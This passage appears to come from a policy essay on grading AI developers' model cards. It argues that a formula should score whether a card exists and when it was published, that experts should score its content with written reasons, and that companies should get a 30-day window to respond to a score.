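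Experts are most useful where a formula would score different cases the same way, since rules written in advance will miss some cases. A reviewer can see that a missing card matters more for a model with new biological capabilities than for a cheaper version of an old one. A reviewer can also recognize a placeholder, notice that a company chose an easy test, or accept that it held back one result for a week while it fixed a security flaw.

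However, outsiders can't reconstruct how reviewers reached a grade. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential and admits that letting experts choose their own weights is in tension with keeping grades consistent. A company that receives a C+ can't find out whether its late card lowered its grade, which weakens the incentive to publish on time.

A formula should score whether a card exists and when it was published, because two honest people with the same records should agree on both. Experts should score the content and give written reasons. The illustrative score already works this way, since reviewers can set the content figure and the timeliness figure is calculated from dates. Reviewers who want to excuse a delay should have to say publicly that they are doing so and how much of it they are excusing.

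Raters can also follow Miller and colleagues, who gave companies 30 days to respond and then published both the first score and the final one. An AI developer with a missing card would have 30 days to publish it and recover some credit, and readers would still see that it published the card only after a warning.
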